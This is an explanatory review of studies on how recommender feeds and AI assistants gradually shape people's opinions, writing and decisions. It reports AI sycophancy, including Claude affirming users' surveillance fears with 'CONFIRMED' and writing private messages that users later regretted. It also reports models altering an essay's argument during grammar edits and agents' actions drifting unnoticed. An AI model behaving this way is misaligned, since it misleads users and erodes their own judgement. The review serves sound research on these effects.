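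These results count against the idea that YouTube was pulling typical viewers towards extremes in early 2023, though they can't rule it out for the years before YouTube changed its system in 2019. The automated accounts also compressed months of viewing into two or three days, and they had no tastes for recommendations to change. Some of the real people had probably used YouTube for years before the study. If earlier recommendations had already shaped their tastes, that influence would appear in the comparison as their own preference.

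*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether recommendations change opinions. The researchers built a site that resembled YouTube and recruited 8,883 people for four experiments. In the first three, participants watched a video about gun control or the minimum wage and then chose up to four more, each time from four recommendations. Some people got two recommendations that took the same side as the video they had just watched and two that took the other side. The rest got three that took the same side and one that took the other.

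The slanted recommendations changed what people watched. Conservatives who received them chose liberal videos 12 percentage points less often, and liberals chose liberal videos 6 points more often. Opinions hardly changed. The few statistically significant differences were about 0.03 to 0.05 on a policy scale from 0 to 1.

The first video mattered more. Liu and colleagues chose it at random for people with moderate views. Among people who then got slanted recommendations, those who started with a conservative video chose far fewer liberal videos, and finished with slightly more conservative opinions, than those who started with a liberal one. With balanced recommendations, the researchers found no clear difference in choices or opinions. This is the pattern one would expect from path dependence.

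The fourth experiment comes closest to testing the worry about small steps. Participants watched a fixed series of videos about the minimum wage that either became increasingly extreme or stayed at the same level. The increasingly extreme series had no detectable extra effect on their opinions.

People watched for about 23 minutes on average, and Liu and colleagues stress that they didn't test exposure over months or years. A small bias could matter much more over that time, as it did in the thesis writer's edits. But the experiments make it unlikely that an ordinary viewer's politics change much in an evening.

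### Switching X's algorithm on and off

A longer experiment had a different result. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) studied nearly 5,000 American users of X, formerly Twitter, in the summer of 2023. X's chronological feed showed posts from accounts the person followed, newest first. In its default algorithmic feed, a recommender reordered these posts and added others. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds for seven weeks and paid them to stay on it.

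Before the study, about a quarter of participants used the chronological feed and the rest used the algorithmic one. Some people in each group had to switch to the other feed. The table shows the differences, in percentage points, between people who switched and people who stayed on their original feed.

| Outcome after seven weeks | Switched the algorithm on | Switched it off |
|---|---|---|
| Gave priority to issues that Republicans stress | +4.7 | +0.9 |
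| Considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Had no positive view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Followed at least one conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

Chance could easily explain all the figures in the last column but probably not those in the middle one. The group that could switch the algorithm off was also three times as large, so an effect of the same size would have been easier to find there. Neither change affected which party people identified with or how much they disliked the other side.

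Opinions shifted in the direction of the content the algorithm promoted. The algorithm showed conservative posts about 20% more often than the chronological feed did, and posts from news organisations 58% less often. It made conservative posts more prominent for supporters of both parties, but opinions seem to have shifted mainly among Republicans and independents.

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the lack of an effect from switching the algorithm off to the accounts people follow. People who switched the algorithm on started following more conservative political activists. Following an account takes one click and lasts until the person undoes it. People who switched the algorithm off kept following the accounts they had picked up earlier, so they still saw posts from many of the same accounts.

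The researchers checked this with a browser extension that recorded what participants would see on each feed, including the one they weren't using. Among people who started on the chronological feed, those who then spent seven weeks on the algorithmic feed had about 60% more posts from conservative accounts in their chronological feed than those who never switched. This figure is rough because fewer than 600 participants in the whole study supplied this data at the end.

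This is path dependence in the strict sense. Two people can use the same setting on the same platform, with the same accounts available to follow, and still see different posts because one of them spent seven weeks with the algorithm first. Switching back to the earlier setting doesn't restore the earlier feed. The bakery owner's packing bench had a similar effect. The experiment didn't vary when people started using the algorithm, though, so we can't tell whether the timing mattered or only the fact that they had used it.

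It also doesn't directly show that an opinion lasts after the algorithm is switched off, because nobody in the study switched it on and then off again. The study compares people who had deliberately chosen the chronological feed with people who had mostly kept the default. The difference between switching the algorithm on and switching it off remained after adjusting for age, education and other recorded traits. But people who seek out a setting may also differ in personality, and Gauthier and colleagues accept that this could explain part of the result.

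The finding casts doubt on a conclusion many people drew from an earlier experiment, that feed algorithms have little influence on politics. In 2020, researchers working with Meta replaced the algorithmic feeds of Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones and found no effect on political attitudes. But if the algorithm's influence comes early and lasts, removing the algorithm later would show no effect either.

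### When the system changes and the person may not

A brief campaign can also have a lasting effect on the recommender. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, report an experiment on a large short-video platform that wanted to encourage people to go to bed. Between 1 and 5 a.m., it promoted clips of celebrities telling viewers to get some rest. Viewers randomly chosen for the campaign used the platform 14.75% more late at night than other viewers, and 2.18% more overall. Their use remained higher for several weeks after the campaign ended.

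According to Luo and colleagues, the recommender had been showing some people fewer celebrity videos than they would have liked, because it had little data on how they would respond. The campaign produced that data, and the recommender kept offering similar videos after the reminders stopped. The feedback loop therefore operates with real users, and a brief change in what they see can alter their feed for weeks.

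On this account, the viewers always liked celebrity videos and the system only revealed this. Their tastes may also have changed during the campaign, and viewing figures alone aren't enough to tell which happened. The same difficulty arises with the baker who discovers that she prefers spreadsheets to small talk. Luo and colleagues describe the outcome as a better match between people and videos, although the campaign's purpose was to get those people to sleep.

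### A model that learns from its own users

Developers of language models create a slower feedback loop when they train new models on text and ratings from people who have used the old ones. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) examines whether this could lock a whole population into a false belief.

In one mathematical model, a group of people and an AI try to estimate an unknown number. The people keep taking imprecise measurements. In each round, the AI combines everyone's current estimates and announces the result, and each person combines the announcement with their own measurements. They treat the announcement as independent evidence, although it partly repeats what they told the AI earlier, so they count the same evidence twice.

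Let N be the number of people plus the AI. The weight λ₁ is how much the AI relies on each person's estimate, and λ₂ is how much each person relies on the AI's. A weight of 1 means taking the other's stated confidence at face value. When confidence travels from the AI to the people and back again, it is multiplied by (N − 1)λ₁λ₂. If

(N − 1)λ₁λ₂ > 1

the recycled confidence grows faster than the new measurements can correct it, and the group becomes certain of a wrong number. Below that threshold, everyone converges on the truth.

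With 100 people, the group passes the threshold if both weights are slightly above 0.1. With one person and one AI, N − 1 is 1, so at least one of the weights must be greater than 1. In this model, a crowd can lock itself into an error with far less trust than a single user would need. Qiu and colleagues add that people may trust a source less as the group behind it grows, so a large population won't necessarily pass the threshold.

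They also ran a simulation in which a small language model played 100 people with opinions taken from a Reddit debating forum. The same model played an authority that summarised those opinions and sent the summary back to everyone. On all four topics, opinions bunched near one extreme. But the instructions specified how much the simulated people should trust the authority, and the authority had no knowledge of its own to add. The simulation therefore illustrates the mechanism but isn't evidence about human users.

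Qiu and colleagues analysed WildChat, a collection of about 838,000 conversations that 167,000 people had with versions of ChatGPT over roughly a year. They measured the variety of ideas in users' messages, concentrating on morality, politics and religion. Variety fell over time in conversations with GPT-4 and rose in conversations with GPT-3.5. On the main measure, the trend also turned downwards at each of the three dates when the chat site moved to a newer version of a model. A feedback loop between users and models would produce this pattern if each new version had learned from what users said to the old one.

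The evidence is weaker for individuals. When the researchers followed the most active 1% of users across these dates, all six measures pointed to less variety, but only two reached statistical significance. Qiu and colleagues say they aren't certain why the drops occurred and call the evidence preliminary.

Even a firm result would be about groups, not individuals. If a hundred bakers ask the same assistant for advice and all adopt the same sensible menu, their streets become less varied, but every baker may be pleased. Or one baker may drift from a café to a delivery kitchen while another does the opposite. Both could regret it, even though the variety of bakeries would not change.

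### How an assistant differs from a feed

A feed shows suggestions as soon as someone opens the app, whether or not they want any. The bakery owner usually starts the exchange herself, with a problem she wants to solve, so she gets far fewer suggestions than a person scrolling through videos, and each is more likely to concern something she cares about. Each suggestion can also have a larger effect, since an unwanted video wastes a few minutes, while her tables were still gone after she closed the conversation.

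An assistant can also give more reasons for its suggestions than a video feed can. A recommended video has a title, a picture and a view count, and people in the study by Liu and colleagues could guess its political side from these only somewhat better than chance. An assistant can explain why it suggests a packing bench and answer questions about it. This gives the owner a chance to find a mistake, which a feed hardly does. But a good argument for each of thirty steps may also persuade her more than thumbnails would.

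A feed has to infer what people want from what they click, but the owner can tell her assistant that she opened the shop to know her neighbours. Her stated aim then provides a baseline that Carroll and colleagues could only approximate with a random feed. Random suggestions wouldn't work as a baseline for advice anyway, because they might have nothing to do with her shop. But many people never state their larger aim, because they are asking about something narrower, such as packed orders.

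Assistants trained on long-run engagement, such as the mental-health chatbot trained partly on return visits, could also have an incentive to make people easier to satisfy. A recommender can choose only among existing items, but an assistant can write something new for an unusual taste, so training may reward it less for moving people towards popular tastes. Training could still reward it for making users content with less, or for leading them to ask for help more often. None of the feed studies measured this.

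The X result is the most relevant to the bakery because accepted suggestions also leave things behind, such as supplier contracts, saved notes and a hired packer. If researchers took the assistant away from the owner in the ninth month to see whether the counter would reopen, they might see no change, even if the assistant's suggestions had led to every step that closed it.

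## Controlled trials with AI assistants

Researchers have also run experiments on people using AI assistants, mostly for writing or personal advice. The longest lasted three weeks, far short of the bakery owner's nine months. But because participants used AI assistants, the evidence is more direct than anything from studies of video feeds or requests from strangers. Writing is a good place to start because researchers can measure how far later drafts have moved from the first.

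### Essays written with a model's help

In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They randomly assigned 45 to write alone and let the other 55 use GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, however they liked.

Twelve of the 55 participants refused to let the model write any of the essay. The researchers counted 28 people, including these 12, as light users because the model had produced less than 40% of their text, according to their own estimates and chat records. The other 27 were heavy users.

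GPT-4o then classified each essay as answering yes, no or neither. The share that took no side was nearly 70% higher, in relative terms, among heavy users than among people who wrote without a model. For example, if 40 of every 100 unaided essays were neutral, about 68 of every 100 essays by heavy users would be. Light users' essays were much like the unaided ones.

Heavy users also rated their essays as less creative, and much less in their own voice, than people who wrote alone rated theirs, but they were about as satisfied with the result. A company that measured only satisfaction, as the approval buttons in deployed assistants do, would have missed the loss of voice.

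Participants were randomly assigned to have access to the model or not, but those with access chose how much to use it, so the comparison between heavy users and people who wrote alone is not randomised. People with no firm opinion about money may be more likely to let the model write for them, and might have written a neutral essay anyway. Comparing all 55 people in one group with all 45 in the other would avoid this problem, but it would measure the effect of having access to the model, which could be small if half the people with access hardly use it.

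The opening questionnaire asked about the writers' habits and their attitudes to AI, but nobody recorded their opinions on money and happiness before they wrote. Abdulhai and colleagues conclude that the neutral essays fail to convey what users thought. That may be right, but some of those users may have had mixed feelings about money and been willing to say so.

### The same drafts revised by students and by models

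A second study by Abdulhai and colleagues avoids the problem of people choosing how to use the model. In 2021, before ChatGPT existed, 86 university students wrote essays for or against self-driving cars, received comments from an expert, and revised their drafts. The researchers gave the same drafts and comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, so they could compare the models' revisions of each essay with the student's own.

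The researchers measured changes in meaning with a program that turns each text into a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar content are close together. The students' revisions were small and went in many directions. The models' revisions were larger and mostly went in the same direction, whichever company had made the model. The models' versions often ended up in a region that contained none of the students' essays.

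The students' revisions resemble the random variation in the thesis writer's edits, and the models' revisions resemble the steady bias. But each model revised each draft only once, so we don't know how much further a tenth revision would move the text.

Some revisions changed the argument. One student wrote that the advantages of self-driving cars did not outweigh the drawbacks, so America was perhaps not ready for them. Claude Haiku, asked to revise for grammar, reversed the claim to say that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits. It kept the conclusion that America was not ready, which no longer followed. A student who was checking only the grammar could easily accept this change.

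Abdulhai and colleagues say that models change an essay's meaning even when asked for minimal edits. But their "minimal" instruction told the model to rewrite the essay and keep to a similar word count, which few people would consider a request for light editing. The table shows how much GPT-5 mini changed the essays' meaning when it had no expert comments to work from, with higher numbers indicating larger changes.

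| Instruction | Change in meaning |
|---|---|
| Revise the essay for grammar | 0.051 |
| Rewrite the essay at a similar length | 0.240 |
| Expand on the ideas in the essay | 0.361 |

When asked to correct grammar, the model changed the meaning much more if it also had the expert's comments. On a second measure, which uses a different scale, the change rose from 0.013 to 0.042. Many of the expert's comments concerned claims and evidence, so the model had received conflicting requests. A writer who asks only for grammar corrections will probably get fairly modest changes, though they are still worth reading.

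No student accepted or rejected any of these edits, so the comparison shows which edits models suggest, and a careful writer might have rejected the worst ones. It is weaker evidence of how far a person drifts by approving one edit after another.

### Writing assistants that take a side

An earlier experiment did let people choose which words to accept. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), 1,506 Americans wrote a short post on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone. The others had a GPT-3 assistant that suggested how to continue whenever they paused. The researchers had secretly set it to suggest arguments either that social media is good or that it is bad.

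People whose assistant favoured social media were about twice as likely to argue in its favour as people who wrote alone, and the critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. Participants' opinions also shifted, but less. In a survey afterwards, 45% of people with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone.

Laziness explains part of the effect on the posts, since people who finished in under 160 seconds followed the assistant's view most. But the effect persisted among people who took four to six minutes. Participants also wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggestion, so they weren't just accepting what the assistant offered.

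The researchers checked whether the assistant won people over gradually, and it didn't seem to. The posts leaned towards the assistant's view from the first sentence, and by about the same amount until the last. But the posts were only about five sentences long, so an effect had little time to build up.

The researchers waited until after the writing task to ask participants what they had thought before it, to avoid committing them to a position. The answers differed slightly depending on which assistant people had used, which fits the older findings on misremembered opinions. So nobody can say exactly how far each person's opinion moved.

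*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, a follow-up published in *Science Advances* in March 2026, reports two preregistered experiments with 2,582 people. Participants' attitudes again moved towards the assistant's position. The topics included the death penalty and whether felons should be allowed to vote, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

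Researchers had instructed all these assistants to take a side. In early tests for the 2023 experiment, GPT-3 tended to agree with people who argued strongly for the opposite view, so the researchers inserted a hidden reminder into the text to keep it arguing for its assigned side. An ordinary assistant has no such reminder and may be more likely to follow the writer's opinion. The experiments are good evidence of what a biased assistant can do, but the bakery owner's assistant wasn't set up to promote deliveries.

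### How readily people follow advice

Personal advice can have larger consequences than a suggested phrase, and people seem to follow it readily. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial with 2,302 people by the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. Most of them talked with GPT-4o for 20 minutes about their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked with it about hobbies.

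Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of people in the advice groups said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5% of those who had talked about hobbies. People didn't seem much more cautious when more was at stake. More than 60% reported following advice that would be hard to reverse, have serious consequences or take a lot of time. These figures are self-reported, and some people may have wanted to sound like good participants.

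Following the advice brought no clear benefit. Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a personal problem felt slightly worse than those who had discussed hobbies, but the difference had gone by the follow-up. People who followed the advice improved more than people who didn't, but the same was true of advice about hobbies. Perhaps people who are ready to change something tend both to follow advice and to feel better.

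Everyone in the trial talked to a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether they would have been better off without one. It also provides little evidence about dangerous advice, because the researchers filtered out potentially harmful replies and had the model write new ones. Without the filter, 22 people would have seen at least one such reply.

The result most relevant to the bakery owner is how readily people take a chatbot's advice. If three quarters of people act on it after one conversation, someone could accept thirty suggestions in a row without being unusually trusting. But Luettgau and colleagues asked only whether the advice had made people feel better. Someone who takes a quieter job on a chatbot's advice may feel much better for a few weeks and still have given up a career they wanted.

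### Three weeks of agreeable advice

Trials with repeated conversations come closer to her situation. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies, including a three-week trial with 1,364 Americans. The researchers randomly assigned people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no AI. People with an assistant had twelve conversations of seven to twenty turns each, so anyone who completed the trial exchanged at least 84 messages with it.

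The researchers chose topics where agreement could do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. They expected sycophancy to matter most when someone was considering something unwise.

Most people still preferred to take personal problems to friends and family. But their preference for friends over the assistant was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale with the sycophantic version than with the neutral one. People with the sycophantic version also rated their satisfaction with their real social lives slightly lower, at 5.51 versus 5.70. As far as the researchers could tell, they spent as much time with other people as before.

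These effects are small, and most didn't grow. The difference in whom people wanted to ask for advice appeared early and stayed about the same. Only people's feeling that the assistant understood them increased over the three weeks, and it increased faster with the sycophantic version.

People's certainty about their own views stayed level or fell a little, and the sycophantic version left them no more certain than the neutral one. This is some evidence that the spiral of growing confidence that Chandra and colleagues modeled doesn't happen to most people in everyday conversations. But the researchers erased the assistant's memory after each conversation, and people could change topics, so a false belief had little chance to build up from one session to the next, as it might over a hundred messages about the same theory.

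Friends who disagree are one of the protections missing from that model. If an agreeable assistant makes such friends seem less understanding, a person might turn to them less often, though the trial found no sign that people had begun to withdraw.

Ibrahim and colleagues had another 500 people try all three assistants in random order without knowing which was which, and 54.6% wanted to keep talking to the sycophantic one. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than anyone else to say that its advice was the most useful.

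### Five days with an assistant that remembers

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, tested whether an AI assistant influences people more when it has information about their lives. In the study, 992 people talked to an AI model about their relationships every day for five days. One version of the model kept summaries of the earlier conversations, another had a description of the person based on a long questionnaire, and the control version had no information about the person.

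With all three versions, people gradually felt closer to the assistant, found it more competent and useful, and became more willing to take its advice. Most of these changes happened at about the same rate whether or not the assistant knew anything about the user. On the first day, people with either personalised version were less receptive to its advice than the control group. Personal information can't fully explain this, because the version with summaries had no earlier conversations to draw on yet. Both personalised versions also had instructions on how to personalise replies, which may explain the difference. Over the following days, the gap narrowed for people with the questionnaire version.

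A growing willingness to take advice could explain how accepting one suggestion leads to accepting the next. But every group used an assistant, so participants may have become more willing partly because they got used to the study. Each day also had a different assigned topic, and some topics may have led to better conversations than others. The analysis excluded people who dropped out, who may have liked the assistant less.

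Akbulut and colleagues also asked people at the end whether they regretted what they had shared or decided during the study. Regret was about the same with and without personalisation, though five days is a short time in which to come to regret a decision about a relationship. The regret question was one of the few in these trials for which people had to look back over more than one conversation.

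Results on personalisation are mixed. In the trial by Luettgau and colleagues, giving GPT-4o personal information raised the share of people who later reported following its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. They asked people weeks later what they had done, while Akbulut and colleagues measured how receptive people felt after each conversation, which may explain the difference. The effects were fairly small in both studies.

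### How the assistant changes

These trials measured changes in people, but the assistant's replies can also change over a long project, because each depends on the conversation so far. A feedback loop could form if a user's enthusiasm makes the assistant more agreeable and its agreement makes the user more enthusiastic. Two groups of researchers have tested the first of these effects.

Jain and colleagues collected two weeks of chats, about 90 messages per user. They gave five models ten accounts of personal conflicts, adapted from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the person telling the story to be in the wrong. Each model answered under three conditions: with no context, with a user's past conversations, and with a short profile drawn from those conversations. The researchers counted a reply as sycophantic if it didn't even hint that the person had done anything wrong.

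| Model | Sycophantic replies without context | Change with past conversations | Change with a profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

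For three of the models, a profile of a few lines had much more effect than two weeks of real conversation, though the profile came with an instruction to personalise the reply, which may have caused much of the effect. Sycophancy also rose when the researchers filled the context with made-up conversations unrelated to the user, by 15 points in Llama 4 Scout and by 9 in Gemini 2.5 Pro. Jain told Zewe, in *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable*, that the length of a conversation may sometimes matter more than its content.

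The researchers also tested whether models adopt a user's political outlook. Users compared explanations of ten policy issues that a model had written with and without their conversations as context. The explanations moved closer to a user's views only when the model could infer those views. The bakery owner's assistant could easily have inferred her interest in deliveries.

The researchers compared replies with and without context, so they didn't show sycophancy rising message by message. They also asked every model the same ten questions, whatever the user had been discussing. GPT 5.1's result shows that more context doesn't always make a model more agreeable.

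In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked a model to choose between two positions on a moral or safety question, had it debate another model for ten rounds, and then asked it again. GPT-5 changed its answer 54.7% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4 did so 24.9%.

Those rates partly reflect the choice of questions. For the safety questions, the researchers picked requests that one model would accept and another would refuse, so the right response was already open to dispute. A choice between two answers can also exaggerate a change of mind. When GPT-5 instead rated its agreement from 0 to 100, its rating moved by about 29 points on average.

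The models' answers changed early in the conversation and then mostly levelled off. Dongre and colleagues also found levelling off, but in a model's predicted words. The models' actions changed more gradually. In tasks where each choice of tool implied a position, their choices kept shifting as the conversation grew longer. A user who checks only what an assistant says about its approach might therefore miss a change in what it does.

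Reading alone can change a model's answers. After Grok 4 read up to 80,000 words of political writing, it changed 27.2% of its answers on political questions, generally towards the author's side. Removing the sentences most relevant to a question didn't reliably prevent this, so the general slant of a long text seems to matter as well as its facts. Nine months of messages about deliveries might similarly affect an assistant's answer to a question about the counter, even if the change can't be traced to any single message.

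The models changed less in research tasks, where they searched for material and took notes, perhaps because less of the original text stayed in the context. AIhub's *The malleable mind* (2026), a summary by Geng, adds that more capable models often shifted more. But the models in both experiments are now at least a year old, and the other speaker in the debates was a model told to persuade, which puts much more pressure on an assistant than a shop owner asking about packing benches.

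### What the trials leave untested

The trials differ in how many steps they followed, what they compared people with, and what they asked people to judge.

| Trial | Steps | Baseline | What people judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abdulhai and colleagues, new essays | One essay, with any number of requests | People who wrote alone | Satisfaction with the essay, its creativity and its voice |
| Abdulhai and colleagues, revisions | One revision per draft | The original draft and the student's own revision | Nothing |
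| *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* | One post of about five sentences | People who wrote alone | The assistant and its suggestions |
| Luettgau and colleagues | One 20-minute conversation | A conversation about hobbies | Whether the advice had made them feel better |
| Ibrahim and colleagues, three-week trial | Twelve conversations | Mainly a neutral assistant, with a survey at the start and a group without AI | Each conversation, and their social lives |
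| Akbulut and colleagues | Five conversations | An assistant without personal information | Each conversation, and regret at the end |
| Jain and colleagues | About 90 messages per user | The same model without context | Political explanations and the model's guesses about them |
| Geng and colleagues | Up to ten rounds of debate, or a long text | The same model's earlier answers | Nothing, since no users took part |

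None of these trials gave people the same suggestions in different orders. Ibrahim and colleagues randomised the order in which people used three assistants, but each assistant responded freely to whatever the person said. The experiment that comes closest to testing whether an early step changes later ones is still the one by Liu and colleagues, who randomly chose the first video that people with moderate views watched.

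None of the trials recorded what people wanted from a project at the start and later asked them to judge the result against it. The essay writers came closest to judging where a whole series of suggestions had led, because they rated a finished essay, but they had never said what essay they meant to write.

Such a trial would need roughly 390 people for each order of suggestions to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, about the size of those in the three-week trial. Keeping the suggestions the same would be harder than recruiting that many people. An assistant normally bases its next suggestion on what the person has already accepted, so two people who start differently soon receive different advice. Researchers could write all the suggestions in advance, but then some would make no sense to a person who had turned down earlier ones. For example, someone who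 had never agreed to deliver would have no use for advice on where to put a packing bench.

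## What records of real conversations show

The trials with AI assistants lasted three weeks at most, and researchers usually chose what people talked about. Records of ordinary use have neither restriction, but they lack a control group.

### One week of conversations with Claude

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations that consumers had with Anthropic's assistant Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. They were looking for what they call disempowerment. On their definition, a conversation disempowers someone if it makes their beliefs about reality less accurate, draws their value judgements away from what they really value, or leads them to act against their values. A transcript seldom reveals a person's values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for each kind of distortion:

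- **Reality distortion potential:** the assistant could lead the user to a false belief, for example by agreeing that the government is plotting against them.
- **Value judgement distortion potential:** the user hands moral questions to the assistant, for example by asking it whether they are a good person.
- **Action distortion potential:** the user hands over decisions or actions that depend on their values, such as what to say to a partner.

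To protect users' privacy, language models rather than people read the conversations. A small model removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the potential for each kind of distortion in each remaining conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe. Asking "should I send this now?" counts as mild potential for action distortion. Regularly asking "what should I do" about significant matters is moderate, and handing over many decisions in several areas of life is severe. If the potential was moderate or severe, the model also looked for signs that the distortion had happened, such as regret or an action based on a false belief.

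The table combines the rates in the paper with those in a shorter summary that Anthropic published.

| What could be distorted | Mild potential | Moderate potential | Severe potential | Signs of actual distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 (0.076%) | 0.048% |
| Value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 | None found |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 | 0.018% |

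In a sample of this size, 0.048% is about 720 conversations and 0.018% is about 270. About one in ten conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs showed signs of actual distortion, compared with about one in fifty of those with similar potential to distort actions.

The rate varies widely by topic. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, compared with about 5% for health and under 1% for software development. Software came up in about 40% of all conversations, which pulls the overall rate down. Someone who mainly asks Claude about their marriage is therefore in a group with above-average risk.

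The ratings are approximate. Opus 4.5 came within one severity level of human raters more than 95% of the time, but the scale has only four levels, so this still leaves room for error. Moderate potential to distort beliefs is about five times as common as severe potential, so if the model rated one in twenty moderate conversations as severe, the severe total would rise by about a quarter. The first screening step also lost slightly more than a tenth of the conversations it should have kept, which lowers the totals.

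### How the conversations developed

Sharma and colleagues grouped similar conversations and had Claude summarise each group. In most groups with moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs, the problem grew as conversations went on. In one group, users who suspected that someone was watching them asked questions such as "am I crazy?" over 30 to 50 or more exchanges. Claude replied with words like "CONFIRMED", and the users then added relatives, colleagues or intelligence agencies to the plot they suspected.

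In these conversations, Claude agreed with something the user already believed far more often than it made things up, which was rare. The user then built on that agreement. Chandra and colleagues modelled this same loop with an ideal Bayesian reasoner.

In conversations about value judgements and actions, users' reliance on the AI mostly didn't escalate. They kept asking for verdicts on the same situation or came back for help with the next decision, but they didn't hand over increasingly important decisions. Steady reliance can still take someone far from where they started, as it did the thesis writer, even though the bias in the edits never grew. But the conversations give little support to the idea that each time people give up a little judgement, they go on to give up more.

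These patterns come from a model's reading of conversation summaries, and the researchers noticed that some of the summaries were inaccurate. The findings are therefore better evidence that such conversations happen than of exactly how common each pattern is.

### Letting the assistant write private messages

Conversations in which users had Claude write their romantic messages resemble a long series of accepted suggestions especially closely. Each ran for 50 to 100 or more exchanges. Claude supplied the exact words and emojis, advised when to send each message ("wait 3-4 hours") and estimated the chances of success. The users sent the messages with few or no changes, then came back and asked what to say next.

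Any one of these messages may have been better than what the user would have written. But after a hundred of them, the other person has got to know someone whose words were mostly Claude's. A user who wanted to be loved for who they are might reject that result, even if they were happy with every message.

In another group of about 50 conversations, users sent partners, former partners and relatives messages that Claude had written or coached them to write. Many then expressed regret, with remarks such as "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". The messages often led to arguments, rejection or a damaged relationship.

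This is the closest any of the evidence comes to showing people approve a suggestion and then reject the outcome. But a single bad message is enough to cause regret, and nothing shows that the people who regretted their messages were the ones who had relied on Claude for a hundred exchanges. Regret was also one of the main signs the researchers used to find these cases, so they can't say what share of people who send such messages come to regret them. And people may regret a message because it failed, even if it expressed exactly what they felt.

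### How users rated these conversations

Claude's users can rate a conversation with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Sharma and colleagues applied the same classification to more than 500,000 rated conversations from late 2024 to late 2025. For each of the three kinds of distortion, conversations with moderate or severe potential got a thumbs up more often than rated conversations did on average.

Ratings were below average when users showed signs of having acted against their values or made a moral judgement that wasn't their own. The same users might have given a thumbs up before they acted. But ratings were above average when users had adopted a false belief. Most of these users still held the belief, so they had no reason to complain. Approval ratings may therefore reflect bad outcomes that users notice, but not those that change how users judge outcomes.

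People choose whether to rate a conversation, and those who do may not be typical. A rating also covers the whole conversation, so it can't show whether the user would have preferred a less accommodating reply at a particular point.

Sharma and colleagues tested whether training could reward such replies by writing 360 prompts that invited them. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each prompt 32 times, then used a reward model to pick the best answer. This didn't make disempowering replies much more or less common. The reward model didn't favor such conversations the way users seemed to, but it wouldn't have removed the problem either.

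The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential rose during the year, with a sharp increase around June 2025. It also rose within the riskiest topics, so a shift towards those topics can't explain all of the increase. The increase roughly coincided with the release of two new Claude models, but it was gradual, and Anthropic reports that sycophantic behaviour has declined from one generation of its models to the next. Users may have become more willing to discuss personal problems, or better models may have given them fewer ordinary failures to complain about, which would make personal conversations a larger share of those rated.

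### What a single conversation can't show

The thirty suggestions the bakery owner accepted might be spread over thirty conversations. In each, she asks a practical question, gets a sensible answer and decides for herself. A classifier would probably rate each conversation as having no potential for distortion, or mild potential at most. Like the raters who compare single replies, it would have no information about what the shop was for unless she mentioned it.

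Sharma and colleagues suggest that small distortions compound, because a person who acts on values that aren't their own ends up in situations that reflect those values and then has to make the next decision from there. The owner was in this position when she judged the packing bench against a room full of bags. They couldn't test this idea because, for privacy reasons, they examined each conversation separately and didn't follow anyone from one to the next.

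A rate per conversation is also a poor guide to how many people have a problem. Suppose the average user has 200 conversations a year and 0.076% of all conversations have severe potential to distort beliefs. If those conversations are spread randomly across users, about 14% of users will have at least one a year. If each affected user has 50 such conversations, only about 0.3% of users are affected. The second possibility seems more realistic for persecution stories that people return to night after night, but the data fit both.

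Sharma and colleagues think their figures for actual distortion are probably lower bounds. A person may act on Claude's advice, regret it and never come back to say so. Others may not realise that anything went wrong, or may realise it only years later. The model also checked for signs of actual distortion only in conversations it had already rated moderate or severe. Mistaken ratings could make the figures too high or too low, but any overcount is unlikely to exceed the number of cases missed because people acted without reporting back.

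Even a large correction wouldn't help with slow drift like the bakery owner's. The method relies on people saying in the same conversation that a message was a mistake, so it can't detect someone who, after nine months, owns a business she didn't set out to build.

### Whether people keep looking at what they approve

Records from coding agents provide evidence about whether people think less about each suggestion as a series goes on. A coding agent is an AI system that edits files and runs commands on a user's computer, often after asking permission for each action. The company that runs the agent can link a user's sessions over several months, which the study of Claude's conversations didn't do.

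Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions of Claude Code, its AI agent, automatically approved every action in about 20% of sessions. Among users who had reached 750 sessions, the figure was more than 40%.

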